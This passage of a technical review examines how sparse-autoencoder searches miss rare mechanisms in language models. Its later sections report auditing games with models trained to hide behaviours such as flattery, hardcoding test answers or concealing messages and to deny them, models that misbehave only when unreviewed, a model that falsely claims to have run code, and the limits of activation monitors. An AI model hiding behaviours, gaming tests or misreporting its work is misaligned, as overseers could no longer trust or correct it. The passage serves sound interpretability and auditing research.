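The simplest check is to retrain an SAE from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%.

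Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some latents would probably stay unique however many SAEs the researchers trained.

Unique latents tended to be harder to describe, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in another run responded to characters inside longer words, so a researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name latent.

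If the unique latents represent real features, this kind of disagreement shows that each run is incomplete. But the latents may be different ways of dividing up one signal, like the "tiles" that Delisle and Tan found. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of features.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Applied to the Llama SAEs, this method would suggest about 131,000 / 0.3, or 437,000 features in total. But it assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found, and SAEs are more likely to find common ones. Suppose a model has 500 common features that every run finds and 500 rare ones that no run finds. Two runs would agree perfectly, and the estimate would be 500, half the true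 total.

### Dictionaries that agree more often

Newer methods produce dictionaries that are more consistent across runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the one-step encoder of a standard SAE with a slower search for the best combination of latents for each activation. Across two image models and two language models, matched latents from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, about 18% higher than the average for six SAE designs.

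They also tested whether consistency correlates with recall, using artificial data built from between 3,072 and 12,288 known features. Standard SAEs recovered fewer features as the total grew and as the frequencies became more unequal. Across methods and settings, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. The researchers caution that agreement alone does not prove recovery. In a real model with far more features than the dictionary has latents, every run could keep the same common features and miss the same rare ones.

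A high agreement score can also come from duplicate latents. In one version of the new method for an image model, the similarity between runs was 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-copies of others. Adding a penalty on similar latents left only one duplicate and lowered the similarity between runs to 0.78, but the latents covered many more directions.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, pooled the latents of eight independently trained SAEs. They measured stability as the average similarity between each latent and its closest match in any other run. For Gemma 2 2B, the pool scored 0.63, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE with the same total number of latents. Pooling adds latents that one run would have missed, but it also adds duplicates. When the researchers tried to remove gender information by switching off 20 latents, the pool did worse than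 the single large SAE, probably because other gender-related latents were still on.

Their other method, boosting, trains each SAE on the error that the previous ones left. It scored 0.58 for stability and reconstructed the activations more accurately. Later SAEs tended to learn more specific patterns, such as the phrase "syntax error" where the first SAE had learned programming terms in general. Boosting could help with rare features because later SAEs don't need latents for common features that earlier ones have already reconstructed. However, every round minimises average squared error, so no round would help much with a feature like the bank's audit feature.

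### Ranking the same latents in different ways

Researchers can also keep the dictionary fixed and change the ranking. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They ranked each SAE's latents by average activity over a whole task, by average activity around important moments, and by the change in activity at those moments.

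They identified the moments by finding points where the robot arm's path could no longer be approximated by a straight line. The event-aligned ranking then compared each latent's activity around these points with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. It subtracted the average first, so constant high activity did not raise a latent's rank. The ranking therefore searches for something like a switch, although it detects a change over time rather than two clusters of values.

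The researchers switched off the top latents from each ranking one at a time and measured the average change in how often the robot completed its tasks. The table gives this change in percentage points for OpenVLA and for the last layer of the movement-producing part of another model, π0.5.

| Ranking | OpenVLA (normally 68.0%) | π0.5 action expert (normally 96.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change at key moments | −19.2 | −81.2 |
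| Average activity at key moments | −4.2 | −96.4 |
| Average activity over the task | −4.5 | −96.4 |
| Random active latents | +0.7 | −7.1 |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned list shared only 5% of its latents with either of the other two, which were almost identical to each other. A team that used average activity would have missed most of the latents with the largest effects. The event-aligned ranking had no such advantage in π0.5. In three earlier layers of its action expert, all three rankings found latents whose removal cut success by more than 95 points, and in the last layer the event-aligned ranking did slightly worse than the others. In the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, no ranking found a latent with much effect.

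The event-aligned ranking can also miss latents, because it selects moments by the arm's movement. For example, it would miss a latent that responds when an object slips from the gripper but the arm continues as before.

Besides serving as a baseline, random latents can show that a latent doesn't have to come from the top of a ranking to have a clear effect. In a separate test, the researchers strengthened a few latents in π0.5 and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. With one randomly chosen latent strengthened, the robot lifted the bowl an average of 6.1 cm higher and completed all 30 trials.

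### A comparison that does not support its conclusion

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, applied different scoring rules during training. They worried that rare, strong features would crowd out moderate, regular ones in a BatchTopK SAE. Their method, Sampled-SAE, therefore scores every latent over a batch of tokens, then selects active latents only from the highest-scoring ones. They reported that the kinds of features learned depended on the scoring rule. For example, L2 favoured variables and HTML tags, while squared L2 favoured comparisons such as "more than".

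The L2 and squared L2 rules always select the same latents. L2 is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations, and squared L2 is the same sum plus a constant, so a latent that scores higher than another under L2 also scores higher under squared L2. Any difference between the resulting features must come from something else, such as chance in training.

The paper also wrongly says that a latent with activation 10 on 50% of samples has a higher L2 score than one with activation 100 on 5%. Over 100 samples, the frequent latent scores √(50 × 10²) ≈ 71 and the rare one scores √(5 × 100²) ≈ 224. L2 therefore ranks the rare, strong latent higher, though the method was meant to rank it lower. For a mechanism that is either off or active at strength *a*, and is active on a fraction *p* of samples, L2 ranks by *pa²*, as an SAE's reconstruction error already does.

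The evidence that each rule found unique features is weak too. The paper lists latents from each Sampled-SAE with their closest matches from BatchTopK, and the matches are poor. But every listed match is one of BatchTopK's ten best-explained latents, so the comparison seems to have covered only those ten out of tens of thousands. This would explain why the closest match for a latent that responds to "St" was one for the name "Robert".

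Random starting weights appear to have mattered more than the scoring rule. When Sampled-SAEs were trained with the same rule but different starting weights, the average similarity of their closest latents was only 0.16 to 0.18, and random directions would give about 0.16 in a dictionary of this size. For SAEs trained with different rules, the similarity to BatchTopK was about 0.72, probably because they and BatchTopK started from the same weights.

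A test with planted features could have shown which kinds of features each method misses. The researchers created 1,024 features, each either common or rare and either strong or weak, and planned to report how many each method recovered in each group. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but the Sampled-SAEs did not train properly, so the paper reports no recovery rates. The experiments on real activations do show that filtering by L2 can double or triple the share of latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

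### Searching for planted features

With artificial data, researchers know every feature and can calculate recall directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. The features' activation frequencies ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents, advantages that nobody has with a real model.

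All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. If each SAE had found exactly the most frequent features, the cutoff would have been a frequency of about 0.09% for TopK and about 3% for the others. The rare mechanism from the worked example has a frequency of 0.001%, far below both cutoffs.

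A search can miss features for reasons other than rarity. When Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency of 0.625%, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only three out of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. Packing 32 times as many features as dimensions into a small space may have made the task unusually hard. On the other hand, the planted features were independent of one another, unlike real features, which may have made it easier.

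*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used more realistic data, with 16,384 features planted in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and others occurred only when a more general feature was active. The best SAEs had an average F1 score of about 0.88 when the researchers used each latent to detect the feature it matched most closely. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully.

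This F1 score measures the quality of the latents, not recall over all 16,384 features. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features cannot have their own latent. The benchmark's rarest features also occur about 0.05% of the time, 250 times as often as the bank's audit feature, so an SAE could do well on this benchmark and still miss every feature as rare as that one.

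### Searching for concepts that people have labelled

On real data, researchers can check a search against concepts that people have labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as breast colour or bill shape. For each attribute, they looked for up to three latents that together were active on the right photographs. The SAEs did much worse than classifiers trained directly on the image model's activations. If such a classifier can detect an attribute and no such group of latents can, the SAE has missed that attribute, although the model may not use the information.

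One failure involved birds with purple underparts. None of the four photographs that most strongly activated the matched latents showed such a bird. Klotz and colleagues blame the rarity of purple underparts in the training photographs. But the dictionary in this example had only 256 latents, fewer than the number of attributes, so its small size may also have contributed. One attribute is also not enough to show how quickly recall falls as attributes become rarer.

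A match can also be false. The researchers made 2,933 pairs of bird images that differed in one attribute, for example by changing a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off accordingly. In larger TopK dictionaries, the latents matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Counting every match as a discovery would therefore have overstated recall.

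Like handwritten prompts, labels also limit the search to concepts that someone has thought to name.

### What a random dictionary scores

If an untrained dictionary can score well on a measure, a good score is weak evidence of what a trained dictionary has found. Klotz and colleagues found that larger untrained SAEs matched human labels better than smaller ones, because a larger dictionary has more latents that might match by luck. They therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's. Three other measures they tested were less reliable, and one of them gave untrained SAEs a higher score than trained ones.

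Korznikov and colleagues ran similar controls on Gemma 2 2B. In their most successful control, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. This control scored 0.87 for automated descriptions and 0.73 for editing facts, while a normal SAE scored 0.90 and 0.72. But the control can still learn a good deal, because a latent within the limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

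The stricter controls are more informative. In one test, the researchers used the single most useful latent to detect a concept such as a text's topic or language, where guessing would be right half the time. A normal SAE with 225 active latents was right 70% of the time, and so was one with completely fixed random decoder directions. With fixed random encoder directions, the figure was 65%. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, so some would correlate with almost any common concept by chance. The normal SAE had a clearer advantage in editing facts, scoring 0.72 to 0.74 compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for fixed decoder directions.

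*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses two kinds of control: SAEs with random weights or shuffled decoder directions, and a perfect dictionary built from 4,096 planted features. A benchmark that does not rank the perfect dictionary above those SAEs is not measuring whether an SAE found the right features.

### What it means to see nothing in a million tokens

Even without a list of mechanisms, researchers can estimate how common an unseen one could be. If a mechanism is active on a share *p* of tokens, the chance of seeing no activation in *n* independent tokens is about *e* to the power −*np*, which is 5% when *np* is about 3. A researcher who sees no activations in *n* tokens can therefore set a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the mechanism's frequency.

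For a million tokens, the bound is three activations per million. The bank's audit feature activates less often than that, at two per million, and a sample of a million independent tokens would contain no activations of it about 14% of the time.

The bound is much weaker when activations cluster within documents. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 independent documents of 1,000 tokens each, and that the mechanism is active on 50 tokens in any document that triggers it. The sample contains only 1,000 independent chances to see the mechanism, so the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% of documents. That corresponds to 150 activations per million tokens instead of three. If many documents came from the same website or company, the bound would be weaker still. The bound also applies only to text like the sample.

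It also assumes that the search detects the mechanism whenever it is active. If the search detected only a fifth of these cases, the bound would rise to 15/*n*.

The same calculation works for candidates that a ranking has rejected. If the bank's team examines a random sample of 300 rejected latents and finds no important mechanism, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rejected latents are important. In a dictionary of 100,000, that could still be almost 1,000 latents.

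### Recall curves

A recall curve shows the share of planted mechanisms that a search finds at each frequency and strength. To draw one, researchers would plant many mechanisms, run the whole search without using their knowledge of them, and count how many reach the final list.

The worked example shows why both frequency and strength matter. Suppose an SAE represents a mechanism only if this reduces the average squared error by at least 0.01, and a team using kurtosis studies only directions with excess kurtosis of at least 10. The table gives the smallest effect *a*, in standard deviations of the noise, that each search could find.

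| Activation frequency | Smallest effect found by SAE | Smallest effect found by kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | None, however strong |
| 1% | 1 | 7 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 |
| 0.001% | 32 | 32 |

The cutoffs are arbitrary, but they show how differently rarity affects the two searches. As frequency falls from 1% to 0.001%, the required effect grows 32-fold for the SAE and less than fivefold for kurtosis. In a real search, recall would decline gradually instead of dropping at a sharp cutoff.

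Published results cover parts of such a curve. Korznikov and colleagues plotted recovery against frequency, but all their planted features had similar strengths. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's chance of having a latent rises with its frequency, but they could not set the strength of the concepts. The four groups that Oozeer and colleagues planned would have varied both frequency and strength. A full curve for a working language model does not seem to exist, though researchers could build one from models with implanted behaviours.

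Each point on the curve would need a fair number of planted mechanisms. If a search found none of 20 at a given frequency and strength, its true recall there could still be as high as 14%. Planted mechanisms must also resemble the real ones, and nobody knows how closely they do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns", phenomena that the designers of artificial data have not thought to include.

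## Are safety-relevant mechanisms systematically missed?

Researchers probably miss mechanisms that are rarely active and that nobody has thought to look for, but no one has measured how often. Mechanisms behind common safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, are easy to find. Researchers can also find a rare mechanism if they guess what triggers it, although the usual search method often finds latents that respond to particular words.

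### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has three premises:

1. Some dangerous behaviour occurs only in rare circumstances.
2. The mechanism behind such behaviour is itself rarely active, weak or hard to describe.
3. Common search statistics give low scores to mechanisms of that kind.

If all three are true, a search that finds nothing dangerous is weak evidence that a model is safe. This would matter most for "enumerative safety", which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes as the ambition to list all of a network's components and confirm that none relates to, say, bioweapons. An incomplete list could leave out a dangerous one.

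The claim about search statistics has the most evidence. SAEs were more likely to capture frequent concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet and in artificial data. Lampinen and colleagues also showed that an influential feature can account for little of the variance.

There is some evidence that behaviours can be rare and hard to trigger. Alibaba's model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, saw no sign of this with their own test prompts. Another team had found prompts that trigger it, but only through a large automated search. This is a fairly minor problem, and nobody knows how many serious behaviours are equally well hidden. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions cyber exploits directed at real people and attempts to cover up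 disallowed actions, but these more serious incidents may not have had rare triggers.

The premise that a rare behaviour has a rare mechanism is mostly conjecture, because a rare behaviour can come from common parts. Suppose the bank's assistant becomes cautious only when a feature for inspections and a feature for official letters are both active. If each is active on one token in 1,000, and they are independent, both are active on one token in a million. An ordinary search would find both features, but neither would look like a detector of auditors. The search would miss what they do together, and a statistic that favoured rare features would not help.

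Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that because a large model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything. They expect it to leave out the edge cases, where risks often arise. This broader argument does not depend on how rare any one feature is. Their evidence is mainly a list of methods that disappointed, and they do not measure which cases an explanation loses. Quemy's compression experiment comes closer to measuring this, since the predictions that needed the most dimensions mostly involved rare tokens.

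### The streetlight critique

The "streetlight effect" that Lampinen and colleagues warned about can also affect which behaviours researchers choose to study. Sharkey and colleagues, under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability", write that researchers have deliberately selected tasks that are simple to define and study. This gives a misleading impression of how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task, and attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

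The standard tasks in circuit research do not involve dangerous behaviour. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) lists studies for replication in which researchers looked for the circuits that complete a sentence with the right name, predict an acronym, decide whether one year is later than another, check that brackets balance, or find the largest number in a list. Li and Subramani's six tasks include school science questions, but none involves dangerous behaviour either.

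Explaining everything a language model does was intractable, so researchers worked on one task at a time. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mixture of circuits behind a vague one. For a task like comparing two years, a person can also guess in advance how a program would do it, and so knows roughly what to look for in the model. This may not be true of dangerous behaviours.

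Even within an easy task, unusual cases can go unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can closely match a model's average performance on a task but poorly match its performance on individual examples.

A related complaint is that researchers pick their best examples from a huge number of candidates. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, warns of "cherry-picked" achievements from methods that have not been evaluated more broadly. GPT-2 Small has about 680 million pairs of neurons, so if one pair in a million looked like a meaningful connection by chance, there would be about 680 such pairs. Three convincing examples would then prove little unless the researcher also reported how many pairs the search had covered, or tested the three on new data. Picking examples this way produces artefacts, which is a different problem from the preference for easy tasks, which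 leaves whole kinds of behaviour unexamined.

### What defenders can say

Easy tasks are useful for testing methods because researchers know the answers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested an automated search on circuits that people had already worked out, and on tiny networks built to run a known algorithm. But success on these tasks is weak evidence of how well the same search would work on a dangerous behaviour.

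Some researchers also check randomly chosen components, as Liu and Han did with 50 from each model. Random audits show what a typical component looks like, but they rarely find a specific one. A random sample of 100 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 has a 0.6% chance of including any given latent.

Refusal is the best counterexample to the worry that research systematically misses safety-relevant mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues describe research that found that a single "refusal direction" in chat models plays a causal role in refusing harmful requests. Other researchers then used this direction to search for prompts that bypass refusal. The mechanism is easy to isolate because anyone can produce hundreds of refusals on demand. But developers deliberately train models to refuse, using many examples, so refusal is a poor guide to whether researchers would find the mechanisms behind unintended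 behaviour.

An imprecise search can also be useful. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it may be hard to distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both can still help find the causes.

Finally, researchers can choose problems because they matter. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. This approach answers the complaint about toy tasks, but it still starts from problems that someone has already identified.

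### Making a rare mechanism common

Researchers usually get around rarity with contrastive selection, which ranks features by how differently they behave on two chosen sets of inputs. Suppose the bank's team writes 100 letters with an audit notice and 100 without, and records each latent's highest activation in each letter. The audit latent is rare in ordinary text but active in half of these letters, so it behaves like the switch in the worked example and its rarity no longer counts against it. However, the team can only write these letters if it has already thought of auditors, and the handwritten prompts of Templeton and colleagues have the same limitation.

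Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used this method on reward models, which score a chat model's possible answers during training. Their data consisted of prompts with two answers each, one that people had chosen and one that they had rejected, mostly on grounds of safety. They first trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on general text, then continued training it on the safety data because such data are scarce. They gave each latent the score

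*s = (c − r) / (c + r + m)*

where *c* is the latent's total activation on the chosen answers, *r* is its total on the rejected ones, and *m* is the average of *c + r* over all latents. The sign shows which kind of answer the latent favours, and the ranking ignores it.

The constant *m* prevents tiny totals from producing extreme scores, but it also makes the score depend on rarity again. Suppose *m* is 200. A latent with a total of 300 on the chosen answers and 100 on the rejected ones scores 200/600, or 0.33. A latent with a total of 2 on the rejected answers and none on the chosen ones scores only −0.01, although it separates the two perfectly. The top-ranked latent in the study scored 0.59, which a latent can reach only if its total activation is at least 1.4 times the average.

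The ranking found safety-related latents. GPT-4o rated the 100 highest-ranked latents and 100 random ones for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5. Ratings for the highest-ranked latents clustered near 5, while those for the random latents were spread more evenly. GPT-4o's ratings were a reasonable substitute for human ones, since the two matched exactly on more than 80% of 500 random latents. But the comparison does not show how many relevant latents ranked lower. If 5% of the latents in the dictionary warranted a rating of 5, that would be about 800 latents, and a list of 100 would omit at least 700.

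Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, controlled the contrast more tightly. They had a language model rewrite queries about politics, pornography, violence and terror to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. They kept latents that were active on enough of the original queries and on few of the rewritten ones. They described 1,758 safety-related latents this way in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

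The number they found depended heavily on how many latents the SAE could use at once. The table compares five SAEs trained on the same layer's neuron outputs, each with about 20,000 latents.

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety-related latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

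A researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have found no safety-related latents, even though the model clearly represents these subjects. With the same query pairs, model and selection rule, a search can return over a thousand latents or none, depending on the SAE.

*Safe-SAIL* also covers only four subjects, chosen in advance, all of which a content filter would look for. A latent for violent text helps detect a violent request, but it is not a mechanism that makes the model deceive anyone.

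### Words mistaken for reasoning

A contrast finds whatever differs between two sets of inputs, which may not be what the researcher was looking for. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this with latents that seem to represent reasoning. They compared worked solutions and other step-by-step answers with ordinary web text, split all the text into 64-token pieces, and took each latent's highest activation in each piece. They then picked the 100 latents with the largest Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. The average *d* of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

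A latent that detects a single word can score just as high. Suppose a latent responds only to "wait", always with the same strength, and the word appears in 50% of the reasoning pieces and 10% of the others. Its Cohen's *d* is 0.97.

Ma and colleagues got similar results when they ranked latents by two other measures. The first was the chance that a latent activates more on a random reasoning piece than on a random ordinary piece, counting ties as half. The second was the ratio of the latent's activation frequencies on the two sets of text. The "wait" latent would score 70% on the first, where a useless latent scores 50%, and 5 on the second. Agreement between the three rankings was not evidence that the researchers had found reasoning, because all three rankings used the same two sets of text and the same words could skew all three.

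To check for this, the researchers inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each latent into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected latents. That range includes small effects and uses each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the latents showed large effects.

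The researchers tested 248 of the remaining latents differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent responded to, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook. The test was demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few exceptions, and many useful latents would probably fail it too. The insertion results are stronger evidence that the rankings mostly picked up wording.

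Amplifying the three top-ranked latents did not improve the model's reasoning either. Amplifying one of them lowered accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty contributes to the problem. Under the shrinkage rule for an L1 penalty, each latent's activation falls by *λ/2*, or to zero if it is smaller than that. For example, suppose reasoning text always contains a cue of size 5 along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies from text to text across 100 other directions, with a typical size of 1 along each. The squared length is then 100 for the reasoning and 25 for the cue. With *λ* = 4, the cue shrinks to size 3 and keeps 36% of its squared length. The reasoning keeps about 1%, because few of its parts exceed 2. A contrast between the surviving latents would therefore find the cue.

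This is a simplified model, and Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents that no single-latent test would detect. But the same thing could happen in a search for deception, since stories about deceit use words like "secretly" more often than other texts do. The matched queries in *Safe-SAIL* remove differences of style but not the concept's own vocabulary, and many of its latents for pornography respond to slang, tags and website addresses. That may be good enough for a content filter, but not for finding a hidden motive, which need not be expressed in words.

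### Finding what nobody has named

SAEs were attractive because they might find concepts nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is still SAEs' main strength. They point out that the best-known negative results come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier trained on SAE latents did no better than one trained on the model's own activations. The positive results come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept, such as learning what makes people click on a headline.

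They use "unknown" narrowly, for concepts that the researcher cannot name in advance but can search for by ranking latents against a measured outcome, such as clicks. An SAE could therefore help safety researchers find an unexpected cause of a bad outcome once they have examples of that outcome. Finding a kind of bad outcome that nobody has seen is harder, because the latents can then only be ranked by activity, and rare latents rank low on that measure.

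### Auditing games

Auditing games test whether researchers can discover a hidden behaviour that another team has trained into a model. In an early game, three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a benchmark. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

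| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model's continuations of many generated texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three techniques without the generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
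| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. Tools that use them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

The way the SAE tool chose latents may partly explain this. It ran each model on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens whose latents did not share a theme. This procedure favoured latents that are strongly active on ordinary questions and easy to describe together. A latent that needs a particular trigger would appear only if one of the 50 prompts contained that trigger.

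In one of the behaviours, for example, the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The chat-only agent rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that look inside the model helped. Asking the model to write users' messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, a trigger the investigators had not thought of.

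But a behaviour with a specific trigger is not always out of an SAE's reach. Another behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared when a user discussed particular laws. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. (Several other tools did better still, with 14 or 15.)

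The agent sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right latents. When it investigated a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE showed latents for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better search statistic would not have helped in that case, because the search had already found the right latents.

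### Are implanted behaviours a fair test?

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while one that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse. The implanted behaviours were also common in the additional training. In one of the two methods, half of the 6,000 conversations demonstrated the behaviour.

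Other factors might make them harder to find. The models had special training not to confess, which a model with a natural fault might lack. Another organisation had trained the SAEs for the original Llama model, so they may have had no latent for something the additional training introduced.

Evidence from natural behaviours is less encouraging for interpretability tools. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from models' answers to real users and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

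Another AI model then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could consult an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in auditing games. However, the two kinds of test differ in their task as well as in whether the behaviour is natural. Here the predictor could already see the behaviour in the transcript and had to judge its cause, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour. The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

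Kane and colleagues tried to avoid having to guess the trigger. They trained models to misbehave, for example by leaving out warnings about obvious dangers, only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. They then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the bad behaviour, without the trigger, while allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. When 5% of the parameters could change, the models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more strongly than the controls did.

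The method also worked on natural cases and on seven AuditBench models that the researchers had selected because they showed their behaviour clearly. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to pretend that it had run code, first by training 5% of the trainable parameters and then by training all of them. The limited training produced 64% as much of the behaviour as the full training. It produced 0% as much for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that nobody had found in the model.

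An auditor who uses this method needs to name a behaviour to write the examples, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly, since those for the AuditBench models were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

None of these tests varies how often a behaviour occurs while holding everything else constant. The AuditBench behaviours range from flattery, which appears in many answers, to hiding messages in text that the model classifies as synthetic training data. But they also differ in subject and in how strange they look, so comparing how often each is found would not isolate the effect of rarity. A direct test would give several copies of one model the same behaviour, with triggers that occur in one conversation in ten, one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and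 then run the same search on each.

### How laboratories choose what to inspect

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods, reports that the company trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to identify the latents that mattered causally. These included latents for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

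Attribution can find a weak latent that affects what the model does, but which latents it finds depends on the behaviour investigators choose to analyse.

Anthropic's more recent plans also concentrate on particular behaviours. Lindsey writes that the interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but over the past year has shifted towards research that could help safety work within 18 months. Two priorities are finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models for misalignment that is not stated in their output. One reason is that newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to detect problems by reading their output.

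Rarity is little problem when investigating a known incident, because the investigators have a transcript in which the mechanism was presumably active. A monitor that reads activations during real use processes far more text than any research sample contains, so it is more likely to encounter a rare mechanism. But it will raise an alarm only if someone has already chosen what it should look for, or if it can detect unusual activity without being given a specific target. Sharkey and colleagues call the second approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It would not need a description of each mechanism, but it would need a reliable way to separate one mechanism from another, and they note that current SAEs identify active latents rather than active mechanisms.
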